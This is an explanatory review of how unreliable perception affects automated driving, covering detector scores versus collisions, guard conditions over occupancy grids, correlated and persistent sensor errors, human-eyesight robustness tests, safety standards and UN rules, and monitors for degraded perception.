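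They also tested detectors in closed-loop driving, using scenes from a recorded drive through a city centre. They ran three detectors, before and after correcting them for the test car's cameras, and passed the detections to two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the neural network Diffusion Planner. The detection score is for vehicles and runs from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of test events that ended in a collision that was the automated car's fault.

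| Source of the objects | Detection score | Collisions with PDM-Closed | Collisions with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Detector A, original | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| Detector A, corrected | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Detector B, original | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Detector B, corrected | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Detector C, original | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
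| Detector C, corrected | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |

Detection scores clearly have some value for predicting collisions. Detector A detected almost nothing before its correction, and collisions fell sharply with both planners afterwards. Among the better detectors, however, a higher score did not always mean fewer collisions. With PDM-Closed, corrected detector C led to the fewest collisions, although it had only the third-highest score. With Diffusion Planner, the correction nearly doubled detector C's score but left the collision rate about the same.

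Diffusion Planner collided more often when given the true objects than when given four of the six sets of detections. Its crashes must come largely from its own decisions, so better perception could do little to prevent them. PDM-Closed had roughly half as many collisions when given the true objects as it had with the best detector, so perception was evidently a large part of its problem.

Differences of a point or two in this table may be due to chance. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve to avoid the car, which probably led to more collisions than there would be in real traffic. Even so, the best detector for one planner is not the best for the other. A rule that leaves out the planner, like Mori and colleagues' rule, can identify the objects that might matter to some vehicle, but it cannot predict how often a particular vehicle will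 crash because it missed them.

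## Making a driving decision more reliable than the percepts behind it

Even when percepts are unreliable, engineers can change the rule that turns them into a decision so that a single wrong percept seldom changes the outcome. Fränzle and Hein develop this approach for risky manoeuvres such as overtaking. They want a vehicle to wrongly start such a manoeuvre far less often than its classifiers make mistakes, which would narrow the gap between classifier error rates and the safety society demands.

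### An occupancy grid and a guard condition

Their vehicle stores its percepts in an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surrounding road into cells. If the classifiers find an object in a cell, the software labels the cell with the object's category. A guard condition is a logical condition on these labels that must be true before the vehicle may start a risky manoeuvre. If it is false, or the evidence is inconclusive, the vehicle does something safer.

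One example is a car that could drive onto the footpath to let an ambulance pass. The guard condition requires an emergency vehicle close behind, a large enough stretch of footpath and cycle lane with nobody on it, a clear path to that stretch, and good enough visibility to judge all this.

In the main example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the car could pass it by using the oncoming lane. The guard condition has two halves, and both must be true:

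guard = *necessary* and *safe*.

*Necessary* is true if an obstacle occupies at least one of the ten cells in the car's own lane that are six or seven cells ahead. *Safe* is true if the oncoming lane contains no pedestrian up to 20 cells ahead, no car between four cells behind and 40 ahead, and no motorcycle between one cell behind and 60 ahead. The lane is five cells wide, so *safe* depends on 5 × (20 + 45 + 62) = 635 percepts. A real condition would be longer, because Fränzle and Hein shortened the distances for their drawing and left out the parts about hidden areas.

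### Finding something and finding nothing

*Necessary* is a chain of "or"s, so one correct detection is enough to make it true. If an obstacle fills five of the ten cells and the system has an independent 15% chance of missing each one, it misses all five about once in 13,000 times.

*Safe* is true only if all 635 percepts are negative. Fränzle and Hein observe that such a condition seems orders of magnitude more fragile than any single percept. Suppose each percept raises a false alarm once in a thousand times. The car then recognizes an empty lane as empty only 53% of the time (0.999⁶³⁵), and in the remaining 47% it waits needlessly behind the obstacle. To keep needless waiting below 5%, each percept could raise a false alarm only about once in 12,000 times.

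*Safe* tolerates some missed percepts, but only for large objects and only if the misses are independent. A lorry fills many cells, and the system would have to miss all of them before the lane looked empty. A distant motorcycle may fill a single cell, and if the system misses that cell, no other percept can make up for it. Errors in *safe* are also harder to undo. A car that overlooks an obstacle in its own lane may well detect it in the next image, but one that overlooks an oncoming motorcycle will already have begun to pull out.

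### Conditions that agree about the real world

Fränzle and Hein's main idea is to reword the guard condition. They call two conditions equivalent if they have the same truth value in every situation that can really occur, though they may differ on faulty percepts.

Such rewordings exist because the real world obeys rules that faulty percepts break. For example, suppose that a flat object on the road matters only if it covers at least six cells, since the car can drive over smaller ones or steer round them within its lane. Then either no cell on the real road contains part of a relevant flat obstacle or at least six do, so "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are always either both true or both false.

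If the grid shows three occupied cells, some percepts must be wrong. The first condition treats the three cells as part of an obstacle that the system has only partly detected, and the second treats them as false alarms. Any threshold from one to six gives an equivalent condition, but each balances the two kinds of error differently.

The 2024 paper defines a false positive backwards, and one of its formulas limits the rate of correct activations instead of incorrect ones. Its calculations still use the intended meanings.

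### The fifteen-cell example

To show how much the choice of threshold matters, Fränzle and Hein consider a patch of road three cells deep and five wide. An obstacle, if present, fills exactly six of the fifteen cells. The classifier detects an occupied cell with probability 0.85 and reports an empty one as occupied with probability 0.2. Errors in different cells are independent.

On an empty road, the probability that at least *k* cells look occupied is

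Σ C(15, *i*) × 0.2^*i* × 0.8^(15−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 15,

where C(15, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cells out of 15. For *k* = 1 this is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96.5%. With an obstacle present, the calculation has to combine the six occupied cells with the nine empty ones.

| Occupied cells required | False alarms on an empty road | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
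| 2 | 83.3% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

(For a threshold of two, the paper prints a miss rate ten times as high, which does not match its own formula.)

Raising the threshold from one to six cuts false alarms about sixteenfold, to less than a third of the rate for a single cell. Detection falls to 83.4%, slightly below the 85% for a single cell. The reworded condition is therefore "safer than perception" only for false alarms.

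The detection figure also depends on false alarms. The classifier reports all six occupied cells only 38% of the time. In the other successful cases, false alarms in empty cells bring the count up to the threshold of six. A classifier that never raised a false alarm but still missed 15% of occupied cells would detect only 38% of obstacles at that threshold, so engineers would have to lower it to benefit from the better classifier. Similarly, a threshold that suits clear weather may be a poor choice in rain, when the error rates change.

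Fränzle and Hein write that the gains become exponentially larger on a finer grid. The arithmetic supports this claim if the errors remain independent. If each cell is divided into four, the obstacle fills 24 of 60 cells. With a threshold of 18 cells, false alarms are then about 4.3% and misses about 0.02%. No threshold on the coarse grid comes close to this combination.

Knowing the obstacle's shape would help too. A count of occupied cells ignores where they are, so six scattered cells count as much as six adjacent ones. Suppose the obstacle is always a solid block of two cells by three, in either orientation, so that it can occupy ten positions in the patch. Requiring at least five of the six cells in any one of those positions to be occupied gives false alarms at most 1.6% of the time and still detects at least 77% of obstacles.

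### Choosing among the equivalent conditions

The six thresholds are a tiny fraction of the equivalent conditions. If reality contains either no occupied cells or at least six, all 4,943 patterns with one to five occupied cells must be errors. The designer can decide separately for each pattern whether to count it as an obstacle.

Fränzle and Hein automate the decision. Their program takes as input the highest rate of wrong activations that society would accept. Among the equivalent conditions that stay within this limit, it searches for the one that most often permits the manoeuvre when it really is appropriate.

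One example of the method uses three percepts and assumes that, in reality, none of them is ever true alone. The condition must be true when exactly two percepts are true, and false when none or all three are. That leaves three impossible patterns, each with a single true percept, for which the program may set the condition to either true or false.

The error rates of the fifteen-cell example show what is at stake. When none of the percepts is true in reality, the condition is wrongly true 9.6% of the time if all three open entries are "false". Each entry changed to "true" adds 12.8 percentage points. Changing all three also raises detection, when two percepts really are true, from 63% to 84%. With a limit of 25%, the program could change one entry, for 22.4% false alarms and about 70% detection. (These figures leave aside the case where all three percepts are true, which Fränzle and Hein's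 formulas include.)

Both rates are sums of fixed probabilities, and each open entry includes or excludes some of them. The task is therefore an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which good software exists. If no setting of the entries stays within the limit, the software reports this, and the designer knows that no rewording of the condition will meet it. In the fifteen-cell example, as long as any six cells could be an obstacle, no equivalent condition can meet a false-alarm limit below 6.1%.

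However, the table of possible patterns doubles in size with every additional percept. Twenty percepts give about a million patterns, and Fränzle and Hein consider the method impractical much beyond that. The 635 percepts in *safe* would give about 10¹⁹¹ patterns.

The paper proposes grouping patterns that have the same probability. If all cells have the same error rates, a pattern's probability depends only on the number of errors of each kind, so the program can count patterns with a formula instead of listing them. But distant cells are harder to classify than near ones, and neighbouring cells tend to fail together, so far fewer patterns in a realistic grid have the same probability. The paper reports no experiments, but a student project was implementing the method in 2024.

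### Where a miss does the harm

The fifteen-cell example suits *necessary*, where a false alarm could send the car around an obstacle that does not exist. In *safe*, the dangerous error is a miss. If the software required six occupied cells before it reported an oncoming vehicle, and the vehicle filled exactly six, the car would overlook it 16.6% of the time. It would overlook larger objects less often, about 0.04% of the time for one that filled twelve of the fifteen cells.

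Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose the car waits behind the obstacle, evaluates *safe* ten times a second, and sets off as soon as the answer is "yes". With a miss rate of 16.6% and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" within a second is 84%. The car could wait for several "yes" answers in a row, but how much that helps depends on whether successive errors are independent.

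The oncoming lane therefore needs a low threshold for reporting a vehicle, but the lane then nearly always looks occupied. Fränzle and Hein recognise that the two halves of the guard conflict and may need a compromise. They suggest rewording *safe* so that an empty lane looks occupied less often. This would make the car more useful, but raising the threshold also makes a vehicle easier to overlook. The optimisation accounts for this by limiting wrong activations of the guard as a whole, whichever half causes them.

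The method also leaves the least room to reword conditions that concern people. A threshold is equivalent to the original condition only if it is no greater than the number of cells that the smallest relevant object fills, so if a pedestrian can fill a single cell, the threshold must be one. A finer grid would spread the pedestrian over more cells, but it would again be unclear whether those cells fail independently.

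### Errors with a common cause

The 2023 chapter by Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues proves limits on how often a guard condition can be wrong, given limits on the error rates of the individual percepts. The proofs rest on an explicit "Independent Labelling Assumption" that, once the real situation is fixed, an error in one percept makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. For the condition "A and B", for example, the probability of correctly finding both true is then the product of the two separate probabilities.

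The first step of the proof works without assuming independence, but it requires the probability of every combination of percepts in every real situation, which nobody could measure for a large grid. Assuming independence reduces these probabilities to one pair of error rates per percept.

Fog and glare violate the assumption, because they affect many cells at once. Suppose the sun blanks out the whole patch in 1% of scenes, so that every cell looks empty. Then no threshold can detect more than 99% of obstacles. With a threshold of one, the miss rate rises from about 1.5 in a million to one in a hundred, more than 6,000 times as high. A test of individual cells would hardly show the difference, since the detection rate per cell falls only from 85% to 84%.

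Shared errors also remove the benefit of the finer grid. If the four small cells within each original cell always fail together, which is plausible when the classifier works from the same few pixels, a threshold of 18 cells out of 60 is equivalent to one of five out of 15, and misses rise from 0.02% to 4.6%.

Fränzle and Hein write that dependence between neighbouring cells is "obviously to be expected" and leave its analysis to future work. They expect the effects to be qualitatively similar, since dependence can also help. For instance, the cells of a real object are connected, so if one cell is occupied, its neighbours are more likely to be occupied too. They add that slight misplacements are more common and less harmful than large ones, and that correct percepts tend to last longer than wrong ones.

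These points are reasonable for separate errors, but a shared cause sets a minimum error rate that no rewording of the condition can lower. The guard for the footpath manoeuvre includes a condition on visibility, which suggests a remedy. If a monitor recognised 95% of the scenes with glare and blocked the manoeuvre in them, the minimum would fall from 1% to 0.05%. The guard would then depend heavily on that monitor, and NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system has failed to notice degraded camera images.

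The same difficulty arises for vehicles that store a list of objects instead of a grid. Fränzle and Hein argue that their analysis should carry over, because a condition on an object list still combines several percepts, such as category, position and size. But a detector that overlooks a car usually leaves out the whole entry. This is like getting all the car's cells in the grid wrong at once, which leaves no correct cells to count.

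### Separate networks and separate sensors

Engineers often try to obtain independent errors by using several networks or several sensors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...*, examined how independent such systems really are. If two networks each err with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err together with probability

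*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose each of two networks errs once in 10,000 times. If their errors are independent, both err once in 100 million times. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.01, both err about once in a million times, so the second network improves reliability a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

The correlations they measured were far higher. They trained pairs of small networks on two public collections of tiny pictures, one of handwritten letters and one of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on the same pictures had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, and varying their designs or starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate pictures lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the animals and vehicles. For two networks that each misread 10% of letters, a correlation of 0.58 means that both misread about 6%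 of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the pictures by how certain the networks were. The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly where they were most certain, and much less where they were unsure (correlations of roughly 0.25). The most certain answers must contain few errors, some of which may come from wrong labels in the collection. Still, the pattern is awkward for a guard condition, because a percept seems most reliable when several networks report it with high certainty.

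They then trained networks to fail on different pictures. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Using views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still didn't match independent systems. These are toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit do. A more general obstacle is that, by Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation, proving a correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy doesn't save the testing effort it was supposed to.

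Manufacturers use the independence assumption, at least as a starting point. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Assuming the sensors fail independently, and allowing for the small sample, the combined system's estimated failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

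Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent performance. That step is necessary even when the dependence is very weak, because a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the failure rate in their example roughly three to six times as high.

Existing tests also do a poor job of covering single causes that make several sensors fail. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed research on faults in cameras, lidar and radar and found little on combined faults. They have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, in continuous bursts and at graded strengths. Engineers could use it to check how a guard condition behaves when many percepts fail at once and stay wrong for several images.

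### Errors that last

How long an error lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 15% of the time and each miss is independent, the chance that any given run of fourteen images contains only misses is about three in a trillion. If the average stays at 15% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to nearly 4%.

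*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) builds such dependence into a tracker. Each object has a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which can change over time. In one recording, a lidar-based detector lost a car for three images, probably because the car was far away and dark objects absorb lidar light. If the tracker assumed a miss rate of 5% and independent errors, its estimated probability that the car was there would fall from 99.9% to 11% after the third miss. If the tracker allows for lasting misses, the probability after the third miss is 87.5%.

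False detections can also last. In another recording, the detector mistook a cluster of roadside objects, apparently a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier posts, for a vehicle. Its confidence was only about 15%, but after four such detections in a row, a tracker that assumed independent errors would calculate a 99.8% probability that a vehicle was there. A guard condition that requires several matching readings can fail in the same way.

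Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on ten recorded drives with 281 vehicles. They used a standard score that starts at 100 and falls with every miss, false detection and mix-up between vehicles. When the tracker allowed for persistent false detections, the score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 points with the strong detector and 1.3 with the simpler one. They suggest that few unexpected misses remained with the strong detector because the tracker already accounted for vehicles hidden behind others.

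*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) tested a condition much like *safe* in simulation. A robot crossed mazes and other maps on a grid. Before each step, it had to certify that every new cell it would cover was free. Each scan gave a noisy reading for every visible cell, and the robot added up the evidence until it passed a strict threshold. If the readings were independent, this rule kept the chance of a collision below 5% over the whole journey.

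With independent noise, the robot completed all 324 missions in the main test without a collision. It needed 45% fewer scans than a robot that always took four at each position. Korchi and Waga then gave each cell an error that partly persisted from scan to scan, so a free cell that looked occupied could keep looking occupied however often the robot scanned it. With this noise, the robot completed none of 54 missions. It avoided collisions by stopping when it could not certify the next step, but the 5% limit no longer held. The robot that always took four scans completed 30 of the 54 missions and collided in seven.

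## Human eyesight as a requirement for machine vision

Combining percepts carefully can make up for some errors, but engineers still have to decide how much noise the perception system itself must withstand. One option is to require it to tolerate any noise that a person can see through. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test that a computer can run.

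### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu and colleagues chose their distortions using a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision. Of 50 standard image distortions, they judged 45 relevant to safety, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They tested eight (Gaussian noise, blur, frost, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and two changes of colour), but not fog or glare.

They expressed the strength of every distortion as visual change, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. For example, brightening a dark picture makes it clearer, while brightening a pale one makes it harder to make out. The same group later used this scale for its continuous-distortion measurements.

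About 2,000 online workers saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether each one contained a car. For each distortion, five people judged each of 1,000 distorted pictures and five judged each original, which gave 80,000 answers across all distortions. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse than on the originals. Visual changes below that point make up the tolerated range. They set one limit for accuracy and another for how often people gave the same answer to the distorted picture as to the original.

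| Distortion | Limit for accuracy | Limit for giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colours | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

The limits are high partly because the question was easy. A shapeless blob on a road may be enough for a person to answer "car", but a vehicle also has to determine how far away the car is. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because smaller drops in accuracy become statistically significant as the number of answers grows. Doubling the number of participants could therefore narrow the tolerated range without any change in human eyesight. The limits do not carry over to other kinds of picture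 either. On a set of tiny, coarse images, the limit for frost was only 0.61.

### Two requirements and a strict test

From these ranges, Hu and colleagues derived two requirements for a network:

- Its accuracy on distorted pictures within the tolerated range must be at least as high as on the originals.
- It must keep its original answer within the tolerated range as often as it does on pictures that have hardly changed.

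The second requirement does not need correct labels, so a manufacturer could apply it to ordinary road footage. It also concerns inconsistent labeling, which mattered in Tempe, where the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. However, the requirement compares two versions of one picture, not successive images.

The human data determine only the range of distortion. Within that range, the test compares each network with its own performance on clear pictures, so a poor network can pass if it does equally poorly on distorted ones. In an example from the paper, ResNet-50 gets one car picture in three right both before and after changes in brightness, which satisfies the first requirement.

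To check a network, a program draws 200 batches of 50 pictures, distorts them at random within the range and measures accuracy before and after. If *g* is the average loss of accuracy and σ measures how much the results vary between batches, the network passes if

*g* + 1.645σ ≤ 0,

which is meant to give 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The loss was 0.45 percentage points and σ was 0.61, so the sum was about 1.45 and the network failed.

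None of the 13 networks passed either requirement for any distortion, but they did better than this suggests. On full-sized photographs, they lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, though on the tiny images one network lost 8 points when the contrast changed. The requirements were also nearly impossible to pass. With ResNet-50's σ, a network would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clear ones. ResNet-50 was already right on 99.53% of the clear pictures, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would fail unless σ fell by more than half. Larger batches would reduce σ, but drawing more batches would not.

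The test is lenient in other respects. It averages accuracy over the whole tolerated range, so a network that lost five percentage points in the most distorted tenth of the pictures, and none elsewhere, would show a loss of only half a point. It also counts a correct "not a car" as a success, so if only one test picture in a hundred contained a car, a network that never reported one would score 99%.

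Hu and colleagues argue that their test finds weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss. Their main example is a network that ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving the same answer before and after compression. The figures behind this example are doubtful. The network was right about 99.4% of originals and 96.6% of compressed copies, so its yes-or-no answers must match on at least 96.0% of the pairs, but the paper reports 93.7%. Finer labels than "car" and "not a car" might explain the difference.

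The networks are now outdated, because much larger ones have since outperformed people on many distortions. The method does not depend on the network, so a manufacturer could apply it to road scenes, pedestrians and fog.

### A perception system modelled on human classification

Two of the same researchers, Salay and Czarnecki, made tolerance of human viewing conditions one of three requirements for an entire perception system. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* draws on a common theory in psychology that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The first component of the proposed system removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and similar conditions, and converts each object to a standard form. A fast neural network then classifies the object. If the network's confidence is low and there is time, a slower program reasons about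 what the object could be, for instance by checking whether a bicycle looks odd because flowers are tied to its frame.

The other two requirements are that the system handle both typical and unusual objects, and that it support both urgent and unhurried decisions. For urgent decisions, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that the network report every category it cannot rule out. In their example, which happens to resemble the Elaine Herzberg case, the network gives a person walking with a bicycle a 55% chance of being a cyclist, 40% of being a pedestrian and 5% of being a car. The most likely label is wrong, but "cyclist or pedestrian" covers 95% of the probability, and the vehicle can choose a manoeuvre that is safe for both.

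This works only if such a manoeuvre exists and the probabilities are realistic, which is least certain when the input is noisy. A 95% guarantee is also far too weak on its own. At the 1,800 decisions an hour used earlier, the list would omit the true category about 90 times an hour. Requiring much higher confidence would lengthen the list until hardly any manoeuvre was safe for everything on it.

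The design is still a proposal, and no experiment has shown that its parts work together. Its first component is the most ambitious, because it would have to undo the effects of bad light or weather before classification begins. Salay and Czarnecki accept that it could not restore information lost to darkness, and they would require it to correct for such conditions only as well as people can.

### What the standards require

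Carmakers follow more general standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that can be dangerous even though no part has broken, such as a network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard's chain of causes, in which a condition such as glare triggers a weakness in the network, the network produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then do something dangerous. Developers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not thought of, and must keep checking this once the vehicles are on the road.

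The standard leaves developers to define "acceptable" for their own system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), developers can choose among several principles meant to ensure that the system is no riskier than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. They then use the chosen principle to set measurable targets for particular kinds of situation.

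ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this process to components that use AI. Developers derive the component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements and must consider robustness, among other properties. Neither standard appears to give a figure for how much noise a network must tolerate or how much accuracy it may lose.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a developer might fill the gap. Their example is software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The software must lose less than 1% of its accuracy in moderate camera noise and light to moderate rain or fog, be right at least 99% of the time, and make at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it would make 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% requirement looks strict but would allow 1,800 errors, while the last requirement allows only one.

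Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list 14 safety concerns about neural networks in four groups: the open world, the data, the networks themselves and their evaluation. One concern is "brittleness", in which a change that doesn't affect the meaning of a scene alters the network's output. Under this heading they include weather, sensor noise and deliberate attacks, as well as objects that appear and disappear between successive video images. They set no limit for any of these because they want to describe the problems in a way that different projects can share, and they regard the remedies as specific to each system.

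Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, found that eight of the nine standards and laws they compared, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, cover robustness. They also assessed camera-based perception and rated all three threats from a lack of robustness as high, though they acknowledge that these ratings rest on their own judgement. They recommend remedies such as more robust training and checks on the training data, but again give no numerical limit.

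All three threats are attacks: an object placed in the scene to confuse the network, manipulated training pictures, and a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues treat unfamiliar driving conditions separately, as a failure to generalise. If "robustness" means resistance to stickers in one document and resistance to fog in another, a carmaker could meet one requirement and believe it had met both.

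### The careful human driver in UN rules

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. It contains two mathematical models of such a driver to help judge whether a crash was preventable. In one model, after noticing another car drifting out of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

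Both official models represent the same careful driver, but they behaved very differently when Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in front of another. The first model braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than they had, perhaps because it reacted to harmless sideways movements. The sample favours the human drivers, because near-crashes by definition include only drivers who avoided a collision.

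Neither model represents eyesight. The 0.4 seconds begin once the other car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, and the model driver detects this equally well in sunshine and fog.

Broader rules for automated driving followed in June 2026. They require a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and manufacturers must monitor performance after sale. One part, a draft regulation on the approval of such vehicles, was still pending in early December. Countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

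These rules do not set a single pass mark either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the global version relies on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. A vehicle could therefore meet the rule with worse eyesight than a person if it drove more slowly or used radar. It could also fail despite excellent eyesight if it predicted badly what would happen next.

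### Arguments for and against the human yardstick

A requirement based on human eyesight is easy to explain. If nearly everyone can recognise a car in a picture, a manufacturer has little excuse for software that cannot. The requirement also takes little time to measure. Hu and colleagues estimate that collecting human answers for one distortion takes about 1,000 seconds of viewing, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training dataset. Finally, the requirement gives engineers a reason to test strong distortions, when they might otherwise test only those their network can handle.

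But human eyesight may be much too weak a requirement for the safety that society demands. A network that is right 99.5% of the time in all tolerated conditions meets the first requirement in principle, yet at 1,800 decisions an hour it makes nine errors an hour. People can drive with imperfect eyesight partly because they look again, notice when they cannot see, and slow down. A network that matches the answers people give after a fifth of a second makes the same errors without these safeguards. On distortions where the best networks now outperform people, the human limit would even allow failures that a good network could avoid.

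A requirement based on human eyesight can also miss failures that people never have. A tiny change calculated to mislead a network is invisible to people, so it lies well within the tolerated range, but Hu and colleagues' test uses random distortions, which would almost never include that change. Salay and Czarnecki propose a stricter comparison that sorts the test pictures by how difficult people find them and requires the machine to get the easy ones right. They would also measure error consistency, but reward agreement only where people are correct, so that the machine isn't rewarded for copying human mistakes. This would catch unexpected failures on ordinary scenes, though finding calculated changes would still take a deliberate search.

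The requirement is also hard to apply to vehicles that have sensors other than cameras. A camera network that loses a car in fog at 50 metres, where a person could still see it, fails the requirement even if the vehicle's radar is still tracking the car. Lidar also has weaknesses for which no human limit exists. Salay and Czarnecki note that lidar can register exhaust fumes on a cold day as a solid object, while a camera easily shows that they are not solid. The UN rules apply the human comparison to the whole vehicle. This avoids penalising the use of other sensors, but engineers can no longer use the comparison to determine how good the camera software has to be.

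Human eyesight is a sensible minimum standard for testing camera software, because failures within the range of human eyesight are hard to justify and often avoidable. But this standard cannot replace a separate limit on how often the complete vehicle may cause harm.

### Monitors that detect unreliable perception

A vehicle also has to recognise when conditions have become too bad for its perception, which is the subject of the US regulator's questions to Tesla. Hu and colleagues' limits cannot be used for this, because calculating visual change requires the undistorted original image, and a car in fog has no clear picture of the same scene to compare with.

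*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests a monitor that uses driving conditions to predict when a standard object detector tends to miss things. The monitor was trained on about 6,100 road photographs and considers the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. It sorts these conditions into ten overlapping ("fuzzy") groups, each with a rule that an engineer can read. The detector was unreliable in two groups, one of them dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and the paper excludes both from the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

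In the remaining conditions, the paper compares the monitor with four others on new photographs. The most important errors were missed vehicles directly ahead. The first column of figures is calculated from the paper's results.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses it caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
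| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 3% |

The paper concludes that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without making the system much less available. The monitor did raise few false alarms, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. The neural network caught 85% of them, but it flagged 77% of the images. Flagging that many at random would be expected to catch 77% of the misses, so 85% is hardly better than chance, especially as the photographs contained only about a dozen dangerous misses.

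For errors of any kind, the fuzzy monitor did slightly better than chance. About 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with 41% of all images that contained an error. But it caught only about 4% of the errors. General facts such as "overcast" or "city street" are probably not enough to predict whether the detector will miss a particular car.

Even without the two unreliable groups, the detector was not dependable. In the remaining conditions, according to the paper, it had dangerous misses in up to 23% of images with a stopped car ahead. At that top rate, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h would crash about 18 times an hour if there were a stopped car every 500 metres and every miss caused a crash. Assuming that every miss causes a crash is deliberately extreme, since tracking software can bridge several missed images, but the monitor would have to catch nearly all the longer runs of misses.

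How many false alarms a manufacturer can accept depends on what the car does in response. Handing control back to the driver 3% of the time would be tiresome and possibly dangerous in itself. Slowing down a little or postponing an overtaking manoeuvre is far less disruptive, so a car that responds this way can use a more sensitive monitor. The more sensitive monitor helps only if its alarms are better than chance.
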